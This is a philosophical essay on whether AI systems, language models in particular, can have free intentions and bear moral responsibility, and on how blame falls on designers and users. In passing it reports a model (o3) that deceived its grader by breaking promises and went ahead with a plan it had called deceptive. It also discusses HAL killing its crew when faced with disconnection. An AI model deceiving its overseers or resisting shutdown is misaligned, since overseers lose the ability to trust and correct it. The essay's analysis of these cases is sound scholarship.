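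A common objection is that the coarse description is just incomplete. Jesús Zamora, commenting on List's post on The Brains Blog, compares it to a weather report. Even a very detailed report may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but that doesn't mean the atmosphere has several real futures. List replies that the fine description has no special authority. He argues that psychology is as good a guide to what people can do as physics is to what particles do, and that according to psychology, more than one action is open to a person. List had also said that he would be refuted if someone showed that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the level of agents. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) offers a probabilistic model, built on List's own assumptions, that is meant to show this. The toy system is consistent, so the disagreement is presumably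 over whether its kind of branching counts as being able to do otherwise.

The luck objection also returns. If John's psychological state fits shooting and not shooting equally well, why is shooting any more his own choice? List answers with the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told Church authorities, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks Luther could have recanted, but standing firm was the only option he could endorse, and he took it because of what he believed. So an act can be undetermined and still fit the agent's reasons. This answer works for Luther but not for John and Jack, whose reasons, in Johnson's story, supported both courses equally.

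The levels argument seems to succeed against the claim that a machine can't be free because its circuits are deterministic. But it shows little more than that, because branching is very common. A tossed coin can land either way if we describe it coarsely enough. What separates Luther from the coin is that he has beliefs and desires and they guide him, so nearly everything depends on List's first and third conditions. A machine that met Johnson's requirement of beliefs and desires would have little further trouble with freedom. (List does not think that free will is enough for moral responsibility, which also takes some capacity for moral thought.)

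### Sampling and commitment

Keshet thinks language models are not free even by compatibilist standards, partly because of how they produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose that after "I will", the model on the ward gives "stop" a probability of 70% and "wait" 30%. One procedure always picks the most likely word. Others draw at random according to the probabilities, so "wait" comes up about three times in ten. Developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the figures become 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. Developers can also restrict the draw to the few most likely words.

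Keshet argues that picking from a distribution in this way is not choosing, because the model doesn't weigh the alternatives or commit to one. He is surely right about the draw itself. If the ventilator keeps running because a random number came out at 0.8 rather than 0.6, nobody has decided anything. This is the luck objection again, and it applies to Johnson's account of John as much as to the machine.

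However, the random draw is only the last step. Developers can remove the randomness by setting the model to always take the most likely word, and the rest of the process stays the same. Any choosing must happen earlier, in whatever made "stop" more likely than "wait". For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end its line with "rabbit" was in place before it drew any of the line's words. So Keshet needs another argument to show that nothing in a model counts as choosing.

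Keshet finds this freedom in commitment. We blame a person who deliberately deceives somebody, because the deception expresses a commitment the person has taken on, but we don't blame a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. A person who breaks a promise can recognize this and admit or disown what they did. Keshet holds that this takes states with original intentionality and an ability to regard one's actions as one's own, and that free will is agency of this kind. A language model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and he thinks it has no capacity to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. He says the same of models that reason at length before answering. A model that drafts several solutions and returns the most frequent one has counted them without judging between them.

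He replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what these models do. This claim needs more argument, since one could equally say that neurons, not reasons, govern the nurse, and o3's choices did shift with its beliefs about its grader.

The point about commitment is stronger. A model that has contradicted itself will often try to reconcile its statements if a user shows it both, but nothing it says has to carry over into the next conversation. Keshet's claim that models have no capacity for ownership goes too far, because they do disown some of the words that researchers plant in their replies, but that capacity is patchy. Commitment also has little to do with sampling. A model that chose its words at random but remembered and kept its promises would be better placed to make commitments than one that always chose the most likely word and forgot everything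 between conversations.

### Being made by somebody else

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that even if engineers built a robot with consciousness, emotions, lasting commitments and the ability to reflect on its own values, it might still not be responsible for what it did. They observe that philosophers usually name some capacity that robots lack, and roboticists then promise it for the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant the robot every capacity and object to how it got them. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument.

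Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can learn and act without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä mean something closer to self-government, an account they take from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his main example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann and, when persuasion fails, hires brainwashers who secretly replace her competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and on reflection approves of her life for the same reasons Ann does. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes them.

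According to Mele, values are not authentically a person's own if the person was compelled to have them and did not arrange the compulsion. Compelled values are ones the person can't shed, because nothing in their psychology would let them bring about the conditions for giving the values up. Such values need not replace earlier ones, as they did when Beth was brainwashed. Mele also counts values as compelled if a devil creates a person with unsheddable values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä put robots in the same position. A new robot has no earlier values, and although it can learn a great deal, it needs a goal, such as maximising a reward, before it will do or learn anything. Somebody has to program that first goal, the robot can't shed it, and it guides everything the robot learns afterwards. Johnson similarly says of a program that works out for itself how to break into computers that,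 even when it learns, "it learns as it was programmed to learn."

The obvious reply is that genes and upbringing make people what they are. Powers used this argument to defend computers, comparing a programmer with a parent. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that something outside a person may determine everyone's character, but they object to the kind of determination a robot undergoes. Their example is a soldier's son whose tyrannical father brings him up to fight. He becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing he grows uncomfortable, questions everything his father taught him, and ends up as a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot doing this.

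The soldier's son does show how upbringing differs from brainwashing. His father gave him values but left him able to examine and reject them. Yet Hakli and Mäkelä already grant that their robot can reflect critically on its values, so they can object only to the few basic goals that reflection can't remove. People have such goals too. Nobody chose to dislike pain or to need company, and hardly anyone could stop. It makes no difference that evolution gave us these attitudes and engineers give robots theirs, because Hakli and Mäkelä themselves say that a compulsion need not come from an agent. If basic attitudes that we can't shed undermine responsibility for whatever develops from them, very few human beings are responsible for anything.

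Having a designer doesn't seem to matter in itself either. Parents might choose an embryo's genes so that their daughter will be kind, and raise her to be kind as well. If at forty she has thought about her kindness, knows what she has given up for it, and wouldn't change, most people would give her credit for it. Philosophers who think that determinism rules out responsibility use cases of design and manipulation to argue that everyone in a deterministic world is in Beth's position. Somebody who wants to excuse the robot but not the daughter has to find some other difference between them, since both were planned.

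One real difference between the soldier's son and a robot may be how many basic attitudes each has. The son could turn against his upbringing because he had another attitude to judge it by, presumably sympathy for the people he was killing. A robot with a single goal has no other goal by which to criticise it. This description fits a robot that consults one reward function throughout its life better than it fits a language model. Developers use rewards to train a language model, but the model doesn't normally consult them afterwards, and it may end up with several tendencies that can conflict, such as being helpful and being careful about explosives.

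Fischer's idea of ownership is harder to apply. Developers could train a model to believe that it is responsible for what it does, and it seems odd that installing one more belief could make the model's decisions its own. But parents do something similar when they treat a small child as responsible before the child really is. This is upbringing rather than manipulation because the child gradually becomes able to question it and sometimes does. Whether a machine could question its training in the same way depends on how its developers build it.

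## Whether the lack of free intentions rules out responsibility

Suppose Johnson is right, and the language model in charge of the ward has no intentions that arise from freedom. It stops the ventilator, and the man dies. Many people would conclude that the model bears no responsibility for his death. Their argument is short:

1. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if the outcome came from something the agent freely intended to do.
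2. A computer never freely intends to do anything.
3. So a computer is never responsible for an outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who grants the second premise and still rejects the conclusion has to find fault with the first. Johnson comes close to asserting the first. She writes that we do not hold people responsible for behaviour they did not intend, or for consequences of intended behaviour that they could not foresee. (She does not infer that computers lie outside morality. She calls them moral entities, meaning that they matter morally without being moral agents.)

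### Blame without intention

A nurse silences a ventilator alarm while she washes a patient. She means to turn it back on, forgets, and goes home. During the night the breathing tube comes loose and the patient dies. She did not intend his death or intend to leave the alarm off, but his family will probably blame her, and most people would think the family had some reason to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of responsibility share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to choose how to act. None of these requires the person to have intended the harm. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020; first published in the 1990s) quotes a definition of *mens rea*, the criminal law term for a guilty mind, that includes negligence alongside purposes and beliefs.

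A defender of the first premise could try to trace the blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist he failed to see did not intend to hit anyone, but he chose to drink and then to drive. Tracing works for the driver, and perhaps for the careless man in Powers's example who trips and hits someone. It doesn't work well for the nurse, because she never decided to run a risk.

A better repair is to require only that the agent *could* have formed the right intention. The nurse knew what the alarm was for and could have decided to check it before she left, so the revised premise allows her to be responsible. It still excuses a person who sneezes, but it also excuses anything that can never form a free intention. The nurse failed to use an ability that, on Johnson's view, no computer has. Negligence therefore shows that the first premise is false as it stands, but not that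 a machine without free intentions can be responsible.

The repair changes what we need to find out, because when we call someone negligent, we look less at what went through their mind than at what they should have known and could have done. Batya Friedman discusses a programmer who was experimenting with a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, when worms were new. He released it on the internet, and it spread much faster than he had expected. Friedman asks whether he was negligent if nobody had the experience to predict this, although people would not accept the same excuse today.

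Parts of that test apply to a language model. Suppose its instructions tell it to compare the consent record with the doctor's notes before it stops any treatment. It can do this and usually does, but this time it doesn't. When a doctor points out the lapse, it compares the records properly for the rest of the night. In a person, we would call that carelessness followed by correction. Johnson would presumably say that the model could not have *decided* to check, because it decides nothing freely. Fischer would ask whether the process that produced the lapse was responsive to reasons. The nurse's case can't settle that disagreement, since both would say that she had the ability they think responsibility requires.

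### What "responsible" can mean

The argument also treats responsibility as a single thing. In 1981 a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed a repairman by pushing him against a machine that cut gearwheels. The arm was responsible for his death only in the sense of having caused it. Causal responsibility needs no intention, and nobody denies that computers can have it.

Philosophers also ask whether an act is *attributable* to someone, that is, whether it expresses what the person wants or cares about. If the nurse stops the ventilator to get the man's money, the act shows her greed even if she can't help being greedy. Attributability requires attitudes of some kind. Philosophers disagree about whether it also requires freedom, since some would say that Beth's long hours after the brainwashing express the dean's values rather than her own. The late snapshot of o3 is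 a reasonable candidate for attributability without free will, since the promises it broke to please its grader show what it had become through training.

A person is *answerable* if others can fairly ask them to justify what they did. The nurse who forgot the alarm had no reason for leaving it off, so she can't give one. But she can say what she ought to have done, accept the criticism, and act on it in future. This requires an understanding of reasons and some ability to change in response to them, but it doesn't require having intended the mistake. A language model can do much of this within one conversation. However, its account of why it acted is often wrong, and unless its developers have given it a memory, it won't retain the criticism after the conversation ends.

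Being open to *sanction* is a separate matter, and whether it requires a free intention depends on what the sanction is for. If we punish people because they deserve it, they surely need to have been able to choose otherwise, or at least to have acted on reasons of their own. Neither is necessary if we only want to prevent more harm, as when people muzzle a dog that bites children without considering whether it freely intended to.

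Even with its first premise repaired, the argument shows only that a machine without free intentions can't *deserve* blame or punishment. The machine could still have caused the harm, its act could still express its aims, and people could still be right to switch it off.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, build their theory on this gap. Their moral agents need only be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and able to cause moral good or evil. They call an agent interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if it can use experience to alter the rules by which its state changes.

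Floridi and Sanders illustrate the idea with two carers, H and W, who look after a patient. Both take in information about the patient, make flexible decisions, and revise their methods based on what has worked before. H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. They argue that if you can't tell which is which from this description, you should accept that both are moral agents.

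The description matters because they hold that something is an agent only at some *level of abstraction*, meaning a chosen set of features to observe. Their example is Menace, a device for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the right box, and after each game adds beads for the moves that led to a win or a draw and removes beads for those that led to a loss. Someone who watches only the games, over a whole tournament, sees a player that changes how it chooses moves with experience, so for that observer Menace is adaptable and therefore an agent. It is neither for someone who also looks inside the boxes, because that observer sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads.

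Floridi and Sanders think the first level is the right one for most modern software, because users can't see the code. A hospital could then apparently turn a moral agent into a mechanism just by publishing its program's code. They do say that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, so the choice isn't simply a matter of taste. But if the purpose is to decide whom to blame, whether patients can see the code seems irrelevant.

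On their view, a moral agent is *accountable* for the good or evil it causes, but it is *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is a source of good, even though the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite doing his best to avoid both, so he was the source of those evils but not responsible for them. People can judge an accountable program by a threshold. For example, they might call an email filter good if it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. If it misfiles more, they can modify it, isolate it from the network, or delete it without a backup.

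These are sensible ways to deal with a bad filter, but they look more like quality control than ethics. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a harmful program with raising the banks of a river that floods, and they agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. Their view of responsibility is therefore close to Johnson's. They separate moral agency from responsibility but keep the link between responsibility and intentional states. Johnson could accept nearly everything they say about correcting machines and still reserve the term "moral agent" for those we can blame.

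In the example of H and W, a camera on the ward couldn't distinguish the nurse who respects the man's wish from the nurse who wants his money, since both press the same switch. Yet the difference matters a great deal. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon reports a similar point by Johnson and Keith Miller, that a traffic light and a traffic officer can do the same job but are not morally the same.

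### From guide dogs to HAL

*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more for moral agency. Sullins also begins with a dog, in his case a guide dog that leads a blind person safely across a road. People praise both the trainer and the dog, and Sullins thinks the dog deserves some of the praise. His cautious reason is that the job is good and the dog does it well. More controversially, he suggests that the dog has wants of its own, which may give it some "meagre" responsibilities.

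On his account, a robot is a moral agent if nobody else directly controls it, if we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm, and if it behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. A surgical robot that a doctor steers from another room fails the first condition. A robot that nurses patients without supervision might meet all three.

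Sullins requires something like an intention, but not a free one, and he calls free will a red herring. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord programmed a robot named PERI either to hold a globe, which stood for doing good, or to drop it. Bringsjord argued that PERI's program determines which it does, and that adding a random element would only replace the program with chance. Sullins replies, much as Powers does, that people are products of their upbringing, so the same argument might disqualify us too.

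That reply shows that a lack of free will rules out responsibility for both people and computers or for neither. It doesn't show which, because some philosophers accept that nobody has free will and conclude that nobody deserves blame. Tollon leaves free will out for a more modest reason. If moral agency depends on autonomy in the full moral sense, we can't say whether machines have it until we settle whether people do, which philosophers have long debated. Johnson and Merel Noorman argue for including free will on the grounds that rules about how something ought to behave are pointless if it can't choose freely. But the written rules of conduct that developers give language models have a point as long as they affect what the models do, and the models often follow them.

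Dennett's conditions are stricter on a different point. He discusses HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills one astronaut outside the spaceship and three more by shutting down the equipment that keeps them alive in hibernation. Dennett thinks a guilty mind doesn't need guilty feelings. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could commit murder because he has purposes and beliefs. Dennett thinks many computer programs have these too, in a rudimentary form.

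Dennett credits the IBM chess computer Deep Blue with its 1996 win in a game against Garry Kasparov. He doesn't credit its designers, because they did not find the winning moves, just as we don't credit Kasparov's teachers with his wins. But Deep Blue could do nothing wrong. It couldn't cheat, and it couldn't throw a game to save someone's life or fail to throw one when it should have. To be morally responsible, it would have needed a much wider world to act in, some understanding of human life, and beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. HAL seems to have such higher-order beliefs and desires when it says it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

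According to Dennett, beliefs about beliefs matter so much because an agent with them can notice how it usually decides, criticise that, and learn to do better. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built that in. It couldn't discuss its own play or see that it was in a rut. A language model can discuss such things at length, so the test today is whether the discussion affects what it does. The late snapshot of o3 called its own plan deceptive but went ahead with it. People do this too, and we usually blame them more because they knew.

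Dennett then considers the excuses HAL's lawyer might offer. HAL may have gone mad under the conflicting demands of the mission. Its training may have been closer to brainwashing than to education, which Dennett thinks depends on whether HAL could still think for itself and take in new reasons. Or it may have acted under duress, because the crew were planning to disconnect it. Dennett thinks disconnecting HAL would have been more like assault than murder, since the astronauts could have restored its memory, but HAL may not have known this. These excuses make sense only for an agent that might otherwise have been to blame, so they would not apply to a thermostat.

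This account requires freedom only in the sense of an ability to respond to reasons, not intentions undetermined by earlier causes. A machine could have that ability even if it lacked freedom as Johnson understands it.

### Punishing what cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks what it would take to punish a machine. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we could in principle punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer. Switching the weapon off or rewriting its program would not be a punishment, because the weapon would not suffer.

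Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion about the law in *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn* (2012). A robot has a body that we could damage, but damaging it would serve none of the usual purposes of punishment. Deterrence, for example, works only if others see what happened to the offender, recognise that they face a similar choice, and choose differently.

Some of this depends on what machines are like. The late snapshot of o3 kept more of its promises when it expected a reward for honesty, so expected penalties can probably change what a language model does. A model might well also learn from reading about what developers did to other models. That would be a sort of deterrence. It would give the model as much reason to avoid getting caught as to behave well, but the same is true of speeding fines.

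Punishment is harder to make sense of without suffering than without remorse, because a person who feels no remorse can still dread prison. If a machine had desires but no feelings, we could frustrate its desires. Whether that would count as punishment depends on whether something can be worse off without feeling anything. It doesn't seem absurd to say that a fined company is worse off, although the company itself feels nothing.

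Sparrow's link between responsibility and punishment is also questionable. A murderer who dies before the trial cannot be punished but is no less to blame. Sparrow could reply that we could have punished the murderer had he lived, whereas we could never have punished the machine. But this shows at most that blaming a machine would have no further use, not that the blame would be mistaken.

Joanna Bryson thinks both sides wrongly assume there is a fact to discover about whether an AI system counts as a moral agent or a moral patient. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues that societies make their ethical systems just as they make their machines, so this is for us to decide. She thinks we could build and treat machines as either, but should do neither.

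If she is right, the argument from free intentions fails, because a machine's lack of free intentions couldn't by itself settle whether a society ought to hold it responsible. Her view is persuasive about legal liability, which legislators do assign, but less so about blame. If a society blamed the nurse for what a clerk had typed into the record, when she was not at fault, it would be mistaken about her, and we could say so without consulting its rules.

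### Agents that are not patients

Sparrow's requirement means that only a moral patient can be a responsible agent. Floridi and Sanders also expect every moral agent to be a patient, but for a different reason. They consider how the classes of agents and patients could overlap, and dismiss any arrangement in which some agents are not patients. Such an agent, they say, would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but which nothing in the world can affect.

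Powers thinks they dismissed this possibility too quickly, because computers could be moral agents without being moral patients. He seems right about their argument. People can damage a computer, and Powers denies only that the damage would matter morally for the computer's own sake, which doesn't make the computer supernatural. But his own position also has a gap. One of the moral theories he considers counts all rational autonomous beings as patients, and a computer that acted on moral reasons of its own might well qualify. He does allow that a computer that showed grief and guilt at the right moments might deserve some kind of respect. But he distrusts likeness to ourselves as a test, since people have used it as a pretext for discriminating against women and minorities.

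In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) pursue the possibility that Powers passes over. They start from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which a person is anyone with two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good (roughly, a view of what is worth pursuing in life). They argue that neither power requires feeling, so a machine with both would be a person in this political sense, with valid claims on us, even if it had no experiences.

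Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that any current system has the two powers, or that future systems will acquire them by accident. Developers would have to build them in, and the powers would have to last, since Rawls has in mind capacities that a person exercises over a whole life. They also reject giving machines with these powers the same rights and duties as humans. Such machines would differ from us in what keeps them in existence and in why they cooperate, so we would have to rethink what humans and machines owe each other.

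Their proposal matters for responsibility because a sense of justice is much of what we look for in someone we hold responsible. If they are right, a machine that became fully responsible might also gain a claim to fair treatment. Unlike with an email filter, we would then have to hear the machine's side before sanctioning it.

### Free will without responsibility

Having free intentions doesn't guarantee responsibility either. By List's three conditions, chimpanzees and other great apes plausibly have free will. But we don't hold a chimpanzee responsible for theft, because it largely lacks the capacity for moral thought, which List thinks responsibility also requires. List treats free will as helping to explain behaviour, whereas responsibility is a matter of what we may fairly demand. So proving that the model on the ward had free intentions wouldn't show that it could understand why stopping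 the ventilator was wrong.

List compares AI systems with companies, which he also regards as agents. Economists explain a firm's actions by its goals and its view of the market, and the firm can keep the same goals while its staff change. Kendy Hess has argued that companies act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms, and so act freely and are morally responsible for what they do. Suppose a hospital company lets its program stop ventilators based on a single entry in a record. Each manager approved one small part of the arrangement, and none intended to put patients at risk. People would still blame the company, and they might be right even if no single manager deserved much blame.

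The example is evidence against the idea that a responsible agent must have one conscious mind in which it forms its intentions. But a company can rely on its members for moral understanding, which weakens the comparison with a computer. When a judge demands an explanation from the hospital company, the people in it understand the demand, feel ashamed or indignant, and vote to change the policy. A fine costs the company's owners money. A computer has no members, so it would need moral understanding of its own.

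### Whom people actually blame

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people attribute responsibility and agency to computers, according to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer studied the mental states people attribute to agents when making such judgments. They gave 513 people a story in which an agent knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants judged how wrong the act was, how much the agent was to blame, and whether it knew of the risk and wanted the harm.

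People's answers were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent. Stuart and Kneer also let them say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, but they generally didn't. Unexpectedly, people were *less* willing to blame the robot when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people become wary of letting the humans escape blame.

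In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), the same two researchers told 347 people about an AI system that risks poisoning others by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Blame depended strongly on whether people thought the system knew about the risk, and they were more willing to think it did when the system was more sophisticated. The results also suggested that people shifted some of the blame from the user to the system when it was more sophisticated.

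In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues report two studies with 3,559 people in all. Participants wanted to punish automated agents but denied that the agents had mental states, and they didn't expect the punishment to deter anyone or satisfy the demand for retribution. Stuart and Kneer's results differ, perhaps partly because the agent in their story takes its risk knowingly. List also cites research suggesting that the public broadly doubts that AI systems have free will. If the people who blame machines share that doubt, they don't treat a free intention as a condition of blame.

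This counts against the first premise if the premise is meant to state what people mean by "responsible", but it doesn't show that machines are responsible. Courts in medieval Europe tried and executed pigs for killing children, and we don't conclude that the pigs were guilty. People judging a story also accept what the story says, so their agreement that a fictional robot knew of a risk is no evidence that any real robot knows anything. People who want to punish a machine but don't expect the punishment to achieve anything may be expressing anger more than a considered view.

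Hospitals and courts still have to deal with the anger. Tollon describes what philosophers call a retribution gap, in which a machine has clearly caused harm and people strongly want to punish somebody, but no human is a fitting target. The dead man's family might be in that position and direct their anger at the nurse who happened to be on duty.

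## How responsibility is placed on designers and users

The nurse on duty may have had nothing to do with the man's death. A company trained the model, the hospital bought it and put it in charge of ventilators, and a clerk typed the wrong entry into the record. Johnson thinks treating computers as independent agents distracts us from people like these.

### Designer, artifact and user

Johnson calls computers moral entities but denies that they are moral agents. She complains that the debate seems to allow only two positions, that computers are moral agents or that morality doesn't apply to them at all, and she rejects both. A running program behaves as it must, like a falling rock, but somebody decided what the program would respond to and how, while nobody decided how the rock would behave. She counts computers as moral entities because of these decisions, which make some human actions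 possible and others easier, and therefore more common.

On her view, an action that someone performs with a computer has three sources. The designer builds the artifact to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, the user supplies an input for their own purpose, and the artifact produces an output that the user could not have produced alone. She compares the artifact to a prosthesis. Only the designer and the user have mental states, but she wants us to evaluate all three. On the ward, we would ask whether the developer trained the model carefully, whether the hospital should have let it stop treatment unsupervised, and whether the model's design makes wrongful shutdowns likely.

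Floridi and Sanders thought that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features we choose to observe. Johnson answered that a choice is irrelevant to moral agency if it leaves out the people who design and use the machine.

Johnson's first example is a landmine that soldiers lay during a battle. Many years later a child steps on it and dies. The mine can only lie still or explode, and enough weight will set it off, whether a soldier's or a child's. Johnson resists saying that the mine acts autonomously, or that it explodes from necessity as a volcano does, even though nobody helps it to explode. The designers deliberately made a device that would work without them, and the soldiers deliberately put it in that field. Neither intended to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off.

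The example shows that people can remain connected to a harm they never had in mind, even decades later, but not how much any of them is to blame. If the soldiers had fenced and marked the field, and villagers had later taken the fence for firewood, the explosion would still trace back to the same designers and soldiers, but most people would blame the soldiers less. We can use Johnson's account to decide whose conduct to examine, but we need something else, such as a standard of reasonable care, to judge it.

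In Johnson's second example, a program searches the internet for vulnerable computers and puts a worm into each one it finds. It reports back to its user and learns which techniques work best on which kinds of machine. Eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson says that the learning doesn't change their relationship to the harm. Their ignorance only means that they are "engaging in risky behavior", because they have started something that they may not fully understand and whose consequences they can't foresee.

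This is consistent with her earlier statement that we don't hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee, because someone can foresee that a program will do unexpected things without foreseeing which, and we can blame them for taking that chance. But the example is an easy one, because the user wants to break into computers and the program does so, though by a method the user didn't expect. It is harder to say who is to blame when people build a learning machine for a good purpose and take precautions, but it learns to do something harmful.

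### Computers as surrogate agents

Johnson and Powers compare computers with people who act on behalf of others, such as stockbrokers, lawyers and managers of performers. Most moral theories describe a person who pursues their own interests within limits set by the interests of others. A stockbroker at work pursues the client's interests instead, and has a personal interest only in doing the job. Philosophers call the rules for such positions *role morality*. Similarly, a user runs a program to get something they want, gives it information, and expects it to stay within certain limits.

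If a broker is careless or exceeds their authority, the client can sue. Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computers too, perhaps before putting them to work. On the ward, a standard of authority might allow the model to adjust a ventilator but not switch it off. A standard of diligence might require it to check a request to end treatment against a second source.

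They also notice that a human surrogate often has a duty to gather the necessary information and keep it up to date, while the adequacy of a computer's information seems to depend on the program and on the person it serves. A lawyer who acted on a misfiled letter without telephoning the client would be at fault, but if the hospital program acts on a misfiled request, we look for whoever failed to make it check. This difference is smaller for a language model that can search the notes and message the family.

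Johnson and Powers say that the comparison will "reveal the moral agency of computers", which seems to conflict with Johnson's claim that computers are not moral agents. Perhaps they mean agency only in the sense of acting for somebody. But a lawyer who forges a document at a client's request is still personally to blame. If computers were surrogates in every respect, they would also bear some of the blame. Johnson can't accept that, so for her the comparison can't extend to blame, and any standard of diligence is a standard for designers and users.

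### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that blaming designers and users for what learning machines do is often unjust. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control.

He says this principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

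Matthias thinks learning machines fit neither case. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly programmed, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child and injures him.

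Some of these machines learn by trial and error while they work. An elevator system has to try new patterns as traffic changes, and some of its attempts will leave people waiting. Traditional engineering treats an error as a flaw that somebody should have removed, but Matthias argues that designers of these machines can't remove the errors without also removing the learning. He describes the programmer gradually changing from a coder who controls every line to a "creator of software organisms" who can't check what they have made. He also thinks reliable averages don't help, because even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, we still don't know who is responsible for what the others do.

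He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, a growing class of harmful actions for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Language models fit this description only in part. Their developers did not write the rules that produce their answers and often can't find those rules. But a developer usually stops changing a model's internal settings before a hospital uses it, so the hospital can test the same model on thousands of invented patients. The hospital can then learn what kinds of mistake the model makes and how often, even though it can't predict the next answer.

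The makers of the robot dog could not have predicted that it would hit this particular child, but they could easily have predicted that a heavy toy that experiments with new ways of running would sooner or later hit somebody, and they could have limited its speed. Matthias admits in a footnote that an elevator company might be responsible for selling such a system without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It seems to be the main point, because we often blame manufacturers for selling something that was bound to cause a certain kind of accident, even though we rarely blame them for failing to foresee a particular one.

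Matthias's argument works better where everyone has been careful. In one of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Suppose a healthy patient gets a false alarm and suffers months of fear and expense. Nobody seems to be to blame, because the designers made the right choice and no expert was available to check the result. But harm without blame is not new. Matthias says that if a technician loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The patient is still owed help and an explanation, and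 we can provide both without finding someone to blame.

### Replies to Matthias

*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) describes several replies to Matthias. Santoro and colleagues deny that responsibility requires control. They point to the practice of holding people responsible for outcomes they could not control, as courts do under *strict liability*, where a defendant pays for harm even if nobody was at fault. Strict liability determines who should pay, so Matthias could still say that the person who pays has done nothing wrong. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that responsibility for dangerous products is part of an engineer's professional duty. This is closer to what Matthias was asking about, since engineers know about the duty when they take the job.

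Johnson herself replies that talk of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about responsibility and about how technology develops. In her view, people determine who can be responsible for a machine through the practices they adopt, and they also decide whether to develop and use a machine that nobody can control. People who worry about a gap seem to think instead that the nature of the machine determines who can be responsible for it. She warns that confident visions of the future can help bring that future about by attracting money and making it seem inevitable.

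She is less convincing when she says those who foresee a gap are talking only about future machines. Matthias wrote that some of the machines he had in mind were already in use, and she quotes him saying so. But the argument about choice doesn't depend on this. Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does, and concludes that using one is unethical. If he is right, whoever decides to use one does something wrong at that moment and can answer for the decision. Matthias avoids this conclusion only by assuming that society can't do without learning machines. That may be true of medical diagnosis in general, but the hospital could have run its ward without letting a model switch off ventilators.

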